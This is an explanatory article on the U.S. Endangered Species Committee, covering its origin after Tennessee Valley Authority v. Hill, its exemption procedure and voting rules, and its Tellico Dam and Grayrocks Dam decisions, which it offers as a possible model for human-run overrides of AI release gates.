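# The Endangered Species Committee as a Model for Overriding AI Release Gates

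## What does the Endangered Species Committee override, and why was it created?

The Endangered Species Committee is a panel of senior United States officials who can let a federal project proceed even if it is likely to drive a protected species to extinction. Congress created it in 1978 by amending the Endangered Species Act, the 1973 law that protects animals and plants at risk of extinction. Its seven members are the Secretary of the Interior, who chairs it, the Secretaries of Agriculture and the Army, the Chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and a presidential appointee from the affected state. Legal Planet's *Don't Be Misled, the God Squad Is Far from God-Like* (2026) explains that the nickname "God Squad" comes from the idea that the committee holds the power of life and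 death over a species. Exemptions were rare until March 2026, when the committee granted the largest one, for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico. It used a separate national security route that, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, involves almost none of the usual procedure.

The committee is also a possible model for decisions about artificial intelligence. A release gate is a rule that an AI model may not be deployed until it meets stated safety conditions. The committee's exemptions are overrides, meaning lawful decisions to let an action proceed even though it fails a rule that would otherwise stop it. Anyone who sets a release gate has to decide whether it should allow overrides too. The Endangered Species Act and release gates both guard against harm that may be irreversible, since extinction is permanent and a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't be recalled once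 copies have spread. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

### How section 7 works

Under section 7 of the Act, as it now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, each federal agency must "insure" that no action it authorizes, funds or carries out is likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species, or to destroy or damage habitat that the government has designated as critical to that species. Because the rule covers actions that an agency authorizes, it also applies to a private company's project if the project needs a federal permit.

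An agency planning a project first asks whether any listed species may be present in the area. If so, it prepares a biological assessment, normally within 180 days, to identify the species the project is likely to affect. It then consults one of two wildlife services. According to *The Endangered Species Act* (Sheikh, Ward and Crafton, 2021), the Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species, while the National Marine Fisheries Service handles marine species and fish such as salmon that swim up rivers to spawn. Consultation is supposed to end within 90 days, although the agency and the service can agree to extend it. Once consultation has begun, the agency may not irreversibly commit resources in a way that would rule out a less harmful version of the project.

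At the end, the wildlife service issues a biological opinion, a written conclusion on how the action will affect the species. If the service finds jeopardy, meaning that the action is likely to threaten the species' continued existence, it must suggest any reasonable and prudent alternatives, which are changed versions of the action that would avoid jeopardy. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, a 2017 report for Congress, gives the examples of changing a project's season, size or extent. Agencies are usually willing and able to make the change, so almost every project goes ahead in some form. An exemption is relevant only in the few remaining cases, where the agency believes the alternatives would defeat the project or, very rarely, where the service can find no alternative.

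*The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (1979), an analysis in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes an early case in which the Pittston Company needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to build a $700 million oil refinery and terminal at Eastport, Maine. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the refinery was likely to jeopardize the northern bald eagle through air pollution, the further development it would attract, and the effect of oil spills on the eagle's food chain. The service recommended several other locations. In January 1979 the EPA refused the permit solely because of the service's conclusion about the eagle.

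The committee acts after the biological opinion. Its members take the finding of jeopardy as given and decide whether the action may go ahead anyway, although they do reconsider whether a reasonable and prudent alternative exists. They therefore override the legal consequence of the finding. The exemption covers the project rather than the species, a distinction the Congressional Research Service calls key, so the Act still protects the same animals or plants wherever else they live.

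### Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill

The 1973 Act had no committee and no exemption for federal agencies, which caused little trouble for a few years. The Environmental Law Reporter's analysis counts only three lawsuits that tried to stop a federal project under section 7 before the amendments. Two of those projects eventually went ahead, one because the court disagreed with the Fish and Wildlife Service about the danger and the other because the agency modified its plans. The third lawsuit concerned the Tellico Dam.

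The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. The reservoir would stretch for more than 30 miles and cover about 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland. TVA promised shoreline development, recreation, flood control and enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. Local citizens and conservation groups were already fighting the dam in court before the Endangered Species Act existed, and an injunction under a different environmental law held up the work until late 1973. A few months before that injunction ended, David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, discovered the snail darter, a three-inch perch, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. In October 1975 the Secretary of the Interior listed the snail darter as endangered after determining that it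 apparently lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood.

The dam's opponents sued in February 1976, when the project was about 80 percent complete. The District Court judge accepted that the dam would probably jeopardize the fish, but he refused to stop it because about $53 million of the $78 million already spent would be wasted. He argued that the opponents' reading of the law would force a court to halt a finished dam if someone found an endangered species in the river the day before the water rose, and that Congress could not have intended that. The Court of Appeals reversed him in January 1977. Its judges reasoned that how close a dam is to completion has no bearing on the harm of losing a unique form of life, and that courts are poorly equipped to put a price on that loss. They saw their job as keeping things as they were until Congress or the executive could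 deal with the problem.

On June 15, 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the injunction by six votes to three. Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the project. Chief Justice Burger conceded that the result might seem curious, but he found the text of section 7 as plain as a statute could be: "This language admits of no exception." Closing the dam's gates would be an action by TVA, and it would eradicate the species. Burger also relied on the law's history. A 1966 act had told agencies to protect threatened species only so far as this was practicable and consistent with their primary purposes. Congress left out that qualification in 1973, and Burger took the omission as deliberate, writing that Congress meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost".

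TVA's second argument was that Congress had kept funding the dam. The appropriations committees of both houses had written that they believed the Act did not prohibit the project. The Court rejected the argument because legislators who vote for a budget may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully, so a budget does not implicitly repeal another statute.

The majority also explained why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. A 1973 House committee report had called the value of species' genetic heritage incalculable, because no one could know which plant might one day supply a medicine. Burger declined to weigh a known sum, even $100 million, against a value of that kind, and he described the policy as "institutionalized caution". Judge Celebrezze of the Court of Appeals had made a related point (quoted in Stromberg, 1978, *The Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978*).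 In most environmental cases, a later court can correct a mistake before the damage becomes permanent, but it cannot correct a decision that wrongly allowed an extinction. This is a good reason for a strict rule when the stakes are irreversible, but it does not show that the rule should never yield. The Court did not claim that it did, and Burger left that judgment to Congress. Justice Powell, dissenting, had "little doubt" that Congress would amend the Act (quoted in des Rosiers, 1991, *The Exemption Process under the Endangered Species Act*).

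### What Congress could have done instead

He was proved right within five months, when President Carter signed the amendments on November 10, 1978. Stromberg attributes them largely to the bad publicity that followed the ruling, and there was plenty of mockery. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Endangered Species*, a television broadcast from the period, opened with senators, congressmen and justices spending taxpayers' money on the welfare of "bats, toads and small fishes". But the hearings in the U.S. Senate's *Amending the Endangered Species Act of 1973* (1978) took place on April 13 and 14, two months before the Supreme Court ruled, and the bill under discussion already proposed an interagency committee to grant exemptions. The Court of Appeals' injunction, by then more than a year old, probably did as much to start work on the amendments as the Supreme Court's ruling did to get them passed.

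Congress had roughly three options. It could keep the absolute rule, let officials waive it at their discretion, or create an exemption that was hard to get.

Environmental groups preferred the first and wanted no changes to the Act. Carter had some sympathy with them. His signing statement, *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978* (Carter, 1978), called the exemption process "not necessary" because agencies had always tried to resolve conflicts and had changed course where they needed to. Three lawsuits in five years is decent evidence for that view. Tellico was harder to resolve because TVA had nearly finished the dam and saw no alternative except moving the fish. Under an absolute rule, the project could then go ahead only through a special act of Congress, and a project with loyal supporters on the appropriations committees had a fair chance of getting one. A House amendment would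 have exempted Tellico outright. The League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species Act* (1978) pointed out the irony of excusing the dam from a procedure that Congress had designed for it, but the final law sent Tellico to the committee.

Senator Stennis proposed the discretionary waiver in an amendment that would have exempted every federal project begun before the 1973 Act or more than half complete, and let agency heads exempt their own projects. This would in effect have restored the 1966 arrangement, in which the duty to protect a species gave way to an agency's own purposes. The League of Conservation Voters' *1978 Scorecard Vote* (1978) records the environmentalists' complaint that the amendment put the fox in charge of the hen house. The League was a campaign group that scored legislators on such votes, so its account is partisan, but the Carter administration also opposed the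 amendment. The Senate rejected it by 76 votes to 22 on July 18, 1978.

The remaining proposal was Senators Culver and Baker's bill, which environmentalists accepted as offering a fair amount of protection. It took the decision away from the agency that wanted the project and gave it to a committee of seven, five of whom had to vote for an exemption. Senator Scott tried to lower the number to four, but the Senate rejected the change 69 to 23, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species* (1978). On July 19 the Senate passed the bill 94 to 3, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 861*. The votes show that almost all senators wanted some way around the rule, but that the Senate refused, by at least three to one, to make it easy.

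Supporters of the compromise wanted different things from it. Baker represented Tennessee, and when the committee refused to exempt the Tellico dam in January 1979, he immediately introduced legislation to abolish the committee and exempt the dam. Carter hoped the members would be "exceedingly cautious". He also asked, in a signing statement that did not bind his successors, that the Secretary of Defense use the separate power over national security exemptions only in grave circumstances, where there was a clear and immediate threat.

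The amendments that created the committee made other concessions too. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *History of the Endangered Species Act* notes that they required officials to consider economic effects when drawing the boundaries of critical habitat. They also narrowed the definition of critical habitat, as Stromberg points out, which left less land for a federal project to conflict with.

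Stromberg thought the compromise incoherent because Congress could not both uphold the integrity of the Act, as it claimed to, and give projects a better chance of completion. He argued that obscure species are in the greatest danger once officials weigh species against the public interest. His example was a $600 million dam project in northern Maine that had initially conflicted with every known population of the Furbish lousewort, an endangered plant with little public appeal.

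He has a point, since a rule with an exemption is no longer absolute. But the absolute rule probably could not have survived 1978 intact. Stromberg himself considered substantial revision inevitable after the ruling, and reports that some people feared the repeal of the entire Act. Congress instead kept the prohibition for every project that did not win an exemption. In 1991, Des Rosiers defended the process against proposals to loosen it, arguing that it had to be rigorous if the Act was to achieve its purpose. On that view, the protection left to a species like the lousewort depended on how much an applicant had to do and prove to get five votes.

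## What must an applicant do and prove to win an exemption?

An exemption ordinarily requires an application, a formal hearing, a written report, and then a vote of the committee. Congress set out this process in section 7(e) to (o) of the Act, and the Departments of the Interior and Commerce added the details in joint regulations. The applicant has to show that the project qualifies, so an application can fail even if nobody opposes it.

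### Who may apply

Three kinds of applicant qualify under the U.S. Code: the federal agency responsible for the action, the governor of the state where it would take place, and a person or company that applied for a federal permit or license. The Congressional Research Service explains that a permit or license applicant qualifies only if the agency refused the application primarily because of section 7. The Pittston Company would have met this condition, since the EPA refused its refinery permit solely because of the bald eagle. A city, a trade association or a conservation group can't apply.

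No one can apply until consultation ends with a biological opinion that finds jeopardy or damage to critical habitat. An agency or a governor then has 90 days to apply. A permit applicant's 90 days start later, when the agency makes its final decision on the permit or, if the applicant appeals within the agency, when that appeal ends. Pittston's case raised the question of whether a company could seek an exemption while it was in court. Since 1982, the 90 days have run from the agency's decision even if a court could review it.

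The application must describe the consultation and explain why the applicant can't change the project to comply with section 7. It must also include the biological assessment, the biological opinion and a description of any alternatives. The applicant sends it to the Secretary of the Interior, or to the Secretary of Commerce if the National Marine Fisheries Service handles the species. That Secretary can reject an incomplete application within 10 days. Otherwise, the Secretary publishes a notice in the Federal Register, notifies the State Department, and asks the governors of the affected states to recommend people for the committee.

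### The three threshold tests

The Secretary has 20 days from receiving the application to decide whether it should proceed. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Consideration of Application by the Secretary* (1985) require the applicant to prove three things.

The agency and the applicant must have consulted in good faith and made "a reasonable and responsible effort" to develop alternatives and consider them fairly. This prevents an agency from treating consultation as a formality in the hope that the committee will exempt its project. The agency must also have completed any biological assessment that the Act required, because without one the committee could not know which species the project would affect.

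The applicant must also show that nobody has irreversibly committed resources in a way that rules out a reasonable and prudent alternative. Otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service, an agency could keep building after a jeopardy finding, apply for an exemption, and leave the committee to approve a loss that had already happened. Even before any such loss, heavy spending creates an argument for finishing the project, and that argument persuaded the District Court judge in the Tellico case. Without this requirement, applicants could create the same argument by spending before they applied.

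Twenty days is not long to check the contracts of a large project, so the Secretary need only resolve the question of committed resources as far as the time allows. The committee considers that question again before voting. If the applicant fails any of the three tests, the Secretary must deny the application and the process ends, although the applicant can challenge the denial in court.

### The hearing and the report

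If an application passes, the Secretary appoints an administrative law judge, an official who runs trial-like hearings inside a government agency. The judge collects evidence but does not decide whether to grant the exemption. The parties are the applicant, the agency responsible for the project, the wildlife service, and any intervenors, who are outsiders with an interest in the case. The judge must admit intervenors who would contribute to a fair determination of the issues, and may consider whether they represent a point of view the other parties don't. A conservation group that can't apply for an exemption can therefore still join the hearing to oppose one.

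The applicant must present evidence on the criteria for an exemption at a public hearing. The parties can object to evidence, offer rebuttals and cross-examine witnesses, and the judge can subpoena testimony and documents. A notice ordinarily appears in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead and must include the questions of fact and law that the hearing will cover.

The regulations also try to keep the people who found jeopardy separate from the people who prepare the case for the committee. An employee who worked on the consultation may appear at the hearing as a witness or a lawyer, but may not advise the Secretary privately. No one who took part in the consultation may supervise the judge or the judge's technical staff. A ban on ex parte communications, meaning private contacts about the case with people who have an interest in the outcome, applies to both the hearing and the preparation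 of the report.

When the hearing closes, the judge sends the record to the Secretary, who can order the judge to reopen it if something is missing. The Secretary then writes a report based on that record. It must discuss whether reasonable and prudent alternatives exist, and compare the project's benefits with those of other courses of action that would conserve the species. It must also summarize the evidence on the project's significance and the public interest, suggest mitigation measures, and address the question of committed resources again. The law does not require the Secretary to recommend a decision.

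The officials who wrote these rules in 1985 expected to use them rarely. They did not seek the White House approval usually needed to collect information from the public because they anticipated "fewer than ten respondents annually". A single contested hearing could involve several respondents, so they probably expected at most one hearing a year.

### The 280-day clock

The committee has 30 days to decide after it receives the report. Without extensions, the limits add up as follows.

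| Stage | Who acts | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Applicant | 90 days | 90 days |
| Threshold decision | Secretary | 20 days | 110 days |
| Hearing and report | Administrative law judge and Secretary | 140 days | 250 days |
| Vote | Committee | 30 days | 280 days |

The applicant decides how much of the first 90 days to use, so an agency that applies on the day consultation ends could have an answer in 190 days. Before that, the biological assessment may have taken up to 180 days and consultation up to 90. If every step ran to its limit, the whole process would take 550 days, or about a year and a half.

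The 20-day and 140-day limits can be extended only if the Secretary and the applicant agree. The Secretary therefore can't lawfully stall a project by taking longer, but on the ordinary route an application isn't automatically approved if the Secretary misses a deadline. There is no provision for extending the committee's 30 days. According to Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, the committee's last ordinary case, over timber sales in Oregon in 1991 and 1992, took more than seven months, slightly longer than the 190 days allowed after an application is submitted.

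The original procedure, set by the 1978 amendments, was slower. A separate review board screened each application and had 60 days from its appointment to decide whether an "irresolvable conflict" existed between the project and the species. If it found one, it had 180 days to write the report, and the committee then had 90 days to vote. In 1982 Congress abolished the board, dropped the irresolvable-conflict requirement, and gave the rest of the board's work to the Secretary. This cut the combined time limits from 330 days to 190.

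The change also made the process less independent. When the case concerns a land or freshwater species, the Secretary of the Interior now screens the application, chooses the judge, writes the report, chairs the committee and casts one of its votes. The public hearing limits this power, because the report must rest on evidence that the other members and the public can read. But the Secretary can still reject an application at the initial screening, where there is no hearing and the only remedy is a lawsuit.

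### Seven seats and five votes

Six of the committee's seven seats belong to federal officials: the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the President's chief economic adviser. The seventh belongs to the affected state or states.

Some summaries, including Kranz's list, omit the Secretary of the Army, although Kranz later gives the correct total of seven members. The text of the Act includes the Army seat, both in the U.S. Code and in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*. The omission would affect vote counts, because blocking an exemption takes three dissenters on a committee of seven but would take only two on a committee of six.

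The President appoints the state member within 30 days of the application, after considering any recommendations from the governor. If the project affects no state, Kranz explains, the President chooses from people nominated by the relevant Secretary. If it affects several, each has its own member. The Congressional Research Service describes each state as having a fraction of a vote. Under the more precise rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), the state members share one vote and decide among themselves how to cast it, so two states in favor and one against can't contribute two-thirds of a vote. The rule includes no method for breaking a deadlock, so members who couldn't agree would presumably cast no vote.

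An exemption needs at least five members "voting in person". Deputies may attend but can't vote, and they count toward the five-member quorum only for business other than votes. (Until 1982, a federal member's deputy had to hold a post that required Senate confirmation.) Section 7 doesn't define "in person", so it is unclear whether a member could vote by video link.

The requirement is five votes regardless of how many members turn up, so each absence leaves less room for dissent.

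| Members voting | Votes needed | Dissents that block an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 or fewer | No valid vote | None needed |

Any three members can therefore stop an exemption by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. A vacant seat has the same effect as an absence. The four-vote rule that Senator Scott proposed in 1978 would have required four members to stop an exemption.

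This rule is demanding if the members decide independently, but less so if they all follow the President, who appoints the six federal officials to their main jobs and also picks the state member. The federal members' departments have different interests, and two of these members oversee the wildlife services that write the biological opinions. But no member is independent of the administration the way a judge is.

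### The four findings

Members may rely on the Secretary's report, the hearing record and any other evidence they receive. The chairman or any four members can also call a further public hearing, which is less formal than the judge's and produces a verbatim transcript. At least five members must then agree on all four of these findings:

1. "there are no reasonable and prudent alternatives to the agency action";
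2. the project's benefits "clearly outweigh the benefits of alternative courses of action" that would conserve the species or its habitat, and going ahead would serve the public interest;
3. the project has regional or national significance; and
4. the agency and the applicant have not irreversibly committed resources in a way that section 7(d) prohibits.

The finding on committed resources, which Congress added in 1982, is the most factual. It depends on who signed or built what and when, and on a judgment about whether that closed off an alternative. The finding that no reasonable and prudent alternative exists is also mostly factual, because engineers and biologists can give evidence on whether a changed project would work and whether the species would survive it. But someone still has to decide how much extra cost or delay is reasonable.

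Significance is a matter of degree. Economists can estimate how many jobs or how much electricity a project would provide, but they can't determine from those estimates how much is enough to count as significant. The standard is fairly low, since a project that matters only to its region can meet it.

The comparison of benefits is the real value judgment. It is separate from the finding that there is no reasonable and prudent alternative. Such an alternative is still the same project, so "alternative courses of action" must be a wider category, or there would be nothing left to compare. If the project is a dam, a wider alternative might be to get the electricity from somewhere else. The members would have to decide whether the dam's advantages over that option are worth the harm to the species. Chief Justice Burger declined to make this kind of judgment in the Tellico case, and Congress assigned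 it to the committee. The word "clearly" means that a narrow advantage isn't enough, but it doesn't provide a way to measure what a species is worth.

The members can approve a project that they expect to cause an extinction, because none of the four findings requires them to conclude that the species will survive. If five members make the findings and establish suitable mitigation measures, the committee "shall" grant the exemption, so the text gives them no general discretion to refuse. But in practice, a member who dislikes a project can vote against the public interest finding, which is broad enough to cover almost any objection.

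### Mitigation at the applicant's expense

Along with making its findings, the committee must set reasonable mitigation measures that are "necessary and appropriate" to minimize the harm to the species. The Act's examples are breeding the animals or plants in captivity, moving them elsewhere, and buying or improving habitat. The applicant pays for these measures, whether it is a company, a state or a federal agency. It can ask the Secretary to do the work but must cover the costs.

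Congress also tried to keep the applicant from delaying the mitigation. All the necessary measures must be authorized before the project goes ahead and funded at the same time as the rest of the project. The applicant must report on its compliance to the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, within a year of the exemption and then every year until it has finished the measures. The Council announces in the Federal Register that the reports are available.

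The applicant must include the cost of mitigation in the project's overall cost but leave it out of any benefit-cost ratio. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of $110 million at a cost of $100 million, and the committee orders mitigation costing $15 million. The true ratio falls from 1.10 to about 0.96, so the dam's costs now exceed its benefits, but the official ratio remains 1.10. The applicant still has to pay the $15 million, but the expense can't make the project fail a benefit-cost test.

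### The treaty veto and other limits

The committee may not consider an application if the Secretary of State certifies, after a review and a hearing, that the exemption and the project would violate a treaty or another international obligation of the United States. The Secretary has 60 days from the application to do this, so the certification may arrive while the judge's hearing is under way. The Congressional Research Service gives migratory birds as an example of where this veto could matter, since treaties with Canada and Mexico protect many of them.

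Section 7 also contains two exceptions to the ordinary procedure. If the Secretary of Defense finds that an exemption is necessary for national security, the committee must grant it. After a major disaster, the President can make the necessary determinations for a project to repair or replace a public facility substantially as it was before. The President must determine that the project is needed to prevent a repeat of the disaster and reduce the potential loss of life, and that the emergency leaves no time for the ordinary procedure. According to Kranz, no president had used this power by March 2026.

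### Why an exemption is normally permanent

An exemption lasts until the agency completes the action. If there was a biological assessment, the exemption covers every endangered or threatened species that the action affects, including any the assessment missed. It also frees the project's builders from the Act's separate ban on "taking" protected animals, which covers killing and harming them, as long as the activity is necessary to carry out the project.

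A permanent exemption protects a project from the kind of last-minute discovery that worried the District Court judge in the Tellico case. Finding another protected species in the river would not by itself stop a dam. The Secretary would first have to find that the project would cause the extinction of a species that the consultation or the assessment had overlooked. The committee would then have to meet within 30 days and decide within 60 whether the exemption should cease to be permanent. If it did nothing, the exemption would stand. According to the eCFR's *Committee review and final determinations*, the holder must avoid any action that would cause the extinction during those 60 days.

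The exception applies only to overlooked species. If the committee knew about a species and the mitigation later fails, the Act gives it no comparable power to reconsider. This makes sense for a dam, since few people would build one if they could lose their permission halfway through. But it means the committee has to get the decision right with the evidence it has at the time.

### What the steps are for

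The limits on who may apply, the threshold tests and the treaty veto screen out weak or unlawful requests. The threshold tests take only 20 days and require no hearing. They also encourage an agency to look seriously for alternatives during consultation, because it can't reach the committee otherwise. The hearing and the report produce evidence and take up half of the 280 days.

Other rules make members publicly accountable for their decisions. The committee must meet in public, open its records and publish a written decision. Members can't send deputies to vote for them, so a Cabinet secretary who is willing to let a species go extinct must vote for that in person. These rules add almost no time to the process, so a faster version could keep them. Shortening the hearing would be harder to justify, because the public could then see how each member voted but would have little evidence for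 judging the vote.

Finally, the applicant pays for mitigation, but only if it wins. It can't know the cost in advance, because the committee sets the mitigation measures when it grants the exemption. An applicant with a weak case risks the cost of preparing its evidence and the embarrassment of losing in public.

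## How did the committee decide the three cases it heard from 1979 to 1992?

The committee decided three cases between 1979 and 1992, and its decisions had limited effect. It refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, but Congress exempted the dam eight months later. It exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which confirmed a settlement that both sides had already reached. It also exempted 13 of the 44 timber sales that a federal bureau had proposed in Oregon, but the bureau never used the exemption.

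### Special rules for the two dams

The 1978 amendments sent both dams to the committee, bypassing the review board that then screened other applications. Congress also told the members to treat both projects as regionally or nationally significant, which left them to decide about alternatives, benefits and the public interest. The law did not yet require a finding on committed resources. The Congressional Research Service traces that requirement to Tellico, where TVA had worked around the clock to finish the dam while others were still debating its future.

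The amendments also exempted both projects automatically if the committee didn't decide by February 8, 1979, 90 days after the law took effect. This reversed the usual effect of inaction, because members could have exempted both dams by preventing a vote. An automatic exemption would also have included no mitigation measures.

The deadline left little time for gathering evidence. The committee held its hearings on a single day, January 8, in Washington, Knoxville and Cheyenne, and stopped accepting written comments two days later. Its staff, who came mainly from the Interior Department's policy office, finished their report on Tellico on January 19. The members met on January 23 and decided both cases that morning.

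### The Tellico Dam

TVA did not argue for an exemption. At the committee's meeting, Secretary of the Army Clifford Alexander asked whether TVA had made a recommendation (Department of the Interior, 1979). Robert Davis, who directed the staff's work on Tellico, replied that TVA's board had not chosen between finishing the reservoir and the main alternative. Because Congress had sent the case to the committee, no applicant had to prove that the dam deserved an exemption.

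The alternative was "river development", in which TVA would remove part of the earthen dam, let the river run freely, and use the valley for farming and recreation. This would preserve the snail darter's habitat and let young fish swim back upstream to spawn. The staff also considered keeping the dam only for flood control, but it would still have blocked the fish.

The strict rule made TVA seriously study the river plan, an option it had neglected for 15 years. When TVA proposed the project in 1963, it did not evaluate any other use for the valley. In 1972 it estimated that none of the alternatives would achieve even half of the reservoir's net benefits. It produced a detailed river plan only after the Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978, and Davis told the committee that the result was "surprisingly well developed".

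The staff then compared the future costs and benefits of each plan, leaving out money already spent. TVA had spent about $103 million by February 1977, but only $22.5 million of that went to the dams. It had spent $25.5 million on land and $35.7 million on roads, bridges and utilities, much of which would be useful under either plan.

Finishing the reservoir would cost another $35.2 million. *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977), by Congress's auditors at GAO, had reported a TVA estimate of $13 million to $19 million. Most of the increase came from $14.5 million for spillways to handle a larger flood than the original design allowed. The river plan would cost $22.5 million, including about $5 million to remove the earthen dam.

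To compare these costs with yearly benefits, the Department of the Interior staff converted them into annual payments, as if TVA were paying off a 50-year loan. Their figures were as follows.

| Millions of dollars per year | Reservoir | River development |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction, operation and maintenance | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in private use | 4.03 | 4.03 |
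| Benefits minus costs | −0.72 | −1.19 |

The reservoir's benefits were mostly electricity ($2.70 million), recreation ($2.50 million) and flood control ($1.04 million). The river plan's benefits were recreation ($3.10 million) and agriculture ($2.00 million). The staff generally chose figures near the top of the plausible range for both options. They described their estimates for electricity and flood control as maximums, and their estimate of the river plan's farming benefits assumed new vegetable and dairy farms that some commenters doubted would succeed.

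The cost of the land was more controversial. TVA had already paid for its roughly 38,000 acres and thought their cost should be ignored. The staff replied that TVA could sell the land for about $40 million, so keeping it for either plan meant giving up that value. This is sound economics, but the annual cost depended on the interest rate. The staff used 10 percent for the land, which it treated as a private investment, and 6⅝ percent for everything else. At the lower rate, the land would have cost about $2.76 million a year, and the benefits of both plans would have slightly exceeded their costs, by $0.55 million for the reservoir and $0.08 million for the river.

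Charles Schultze, the President's chief economic adviser, made the best-known claim from the meeting, that the project was 95 percent complete and even the cost of finishing it exceeded the benefits. "It doesn't pay," he said, and the audience applauded when he added that this reflected on the original design. His claim was true on the staff's figures but would have been false with a lower interest rate for the land.

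The case for refusing the exemption did not depend on that claim, because the Act requires comparing the project with its alternatives, and the land cost the same under both plans. Whatever the interest rate, the reservoir was ahead by about $0.47 million a year. The staff also listed considerations that they couldn't price. The reservoir would flood most of 280 archaeological sites, along with places important to Cherokee history, and destroy the only habitat known to suit the snail darter. In the reservoir's favor, people would enjoy living beside a lake. Jobs didn't clearly favor either plan, because TVA expected the river plan to create more jobs after ten years (3,025 against 2,675) but the reservoir to produce higher total wages.

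With estimates this uncertain, it is hard to say that an advantage of less than half a million dollars "clearly" outweighs the alternative. Schultze moved to deny the exemption for this reason and because the river plan was itself a reasonable and prudent alternative, either of which would have been enough. Richard Frank, the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, seconded the motion, and all seven members voted for it.

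They included William Willis, the member for Tennessee, even though the state's entire congressional delegation wanted the dam. In a survey of one Tennessee district, 82 percent of the 13,046 people who replied also favored finishing it, although replies came from only about 7 percent of the households that received the survey. Willis said that Congress had made the committee's job "relatively simple", because it should refuse an exemption if any reasonable and prudent alternative existed.

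The members may have reached the same decision under a looser test. A government report on Tellico's options, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1978) publicized in August 1978, had predicted that value judgments would be "more controlling than the facts", since the figures gave some support to either plan. The committee's chairman, Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, called the project "ill-conceived and uneconomical in the first place" and regretted that the snail darter would get the credit for stopping it. But a committee that wanted the dam would have had to explain in writing why the river plan was unreasonable, even though TVA itself had presented it as an option.

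The staff also estimated the cost of the mitigation measures that would have accompanied an exemption. Moving snail darters to other rivers, monitoring them, and learning to breed them in captivity would cost $280,000 at first and at least $35,000 a year afterwards. The initial cost was less than 1 percent of the money needed to finish the dam, so it would not have discouraged TVA. But the measures might not work. The Fish and Wildlife Service thought it would take 5 to 15 years to know whether the transplanted populations would last, and every young fish that biologists had tried to raise in captivity had died.

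### The 1979 rider and the snail darter

Congress overrode the committee's refusal eight months later. On June 18, 1979, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to a bill funding energy and water projects. The amendment exempted Tellico from the Endangered Species Act and other laws, which was more than the committee had the power to do. The House accepted it by voice vote with little discussion. On July 17 the Senate voted 53 to 45 to remove it, but House and Senate negotiators put it back, and on September 10 the Senate accepted it 48 to 44. President Carter signed the bill on September 25 and expressed regret about the dam. TVA credits the amendment to Senator Baker.

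The Senate's position changed only slightly between July and September. The dam's supporters gained three votes and its opponents lost nine, partly because fewer senators voted. The amendment was attached to a bill that funded projects across the country, so senators who opposed the dam had other reasons to let the bill pass. The amendment needed only a majority. Its supporters did not have to show that the river plan was unreasonable or that the reservoir's benefits clearly outweighed it, and they avoided the public comparison of costs that had defeated the dam in January.

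Those who lose before the committee can still go to Congress, which seriously limits what the committee can achieve. One argument for an exemption procedure is that it gives people with hard cases an alternative to Congress. In Tellico's case, the procedure at least made the losers go to Congress openly, against a unanimous decision and a published analysis, and this was almost enough to stop them in the Senate.

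TVA closed the dam's gates on November 29, 1979, and the snail darter disappeared from that part of the Little Tennessee River. By July 1984 biologists had found small populations at nine locations elsewhere in the Tennessee River system, and the Fish and Wildlife Service changed the fish's status from endangered to threatened. In 2022 the Service declared it recovered and removed it from the list.

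The committee's staff reported in 1979 that some fish biologists expected a proper search to turn up more snail darters. TVA's biologists had searched extensively and found no others, so it was reasonable to assume that the population above the dam was the only one. That assumption was wrong, or at least the dam did not cause the extinction it implied.

The committee's staff had found general agreement that the snail darter belonged to a unique evolutionary lineage. In 2025, however, researchers led by Thomas Near of Yale University argued in *Current Biology* that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, a species named in the nineteenth century. If they are right, closing the dam could not have made a whole species extinct, although it could still have eliminated a distinct population.

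None of this affects the committee's comparison between the reservoir and the river, which would have been almost as close without the fish. But it does show a weakness in the procedure, which lets members decide that a project is worth the harm to a species without giving them a way to correct a mistake about that harm.

### The Grayrocks Dam

The other case on January 23 was much easier. A group of public power companies was building the Grayrocks Dam on the Laramie River in Wyoming to provide cooling water for three coal-fired plants, which would produce 1,500 megawatts for customers in eight states. Section 7 applied because the project needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and had a guarantee from the Rural Electrification Administration, a federal lender, for about two-thirds of its construction costs.

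The species at risk was the whooping crane, of which about 115 remained in the wild, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). On their spring migration from Texas to Canada, the cranes rested on sandbars in the Platte River in Nebraska, nearly 300 miles downstream from the dam. Trees and tall plants were already spreading as the river narrowed. The Fish and Wildlife Service feared that taking more water would make the sandbars unsuitable for the cranes.

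The finding of jeopardy depended heavily on how much water other projects were expected to take. The Service estimated that the dam alone would remove 23,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), or roughly 2 percent of the river's average flow at a point upstream from the cranes' habitat. Four other projects would bring the total loss to nearly 172,000 acre-feet by 2000, or almost 20 percent of the flow.

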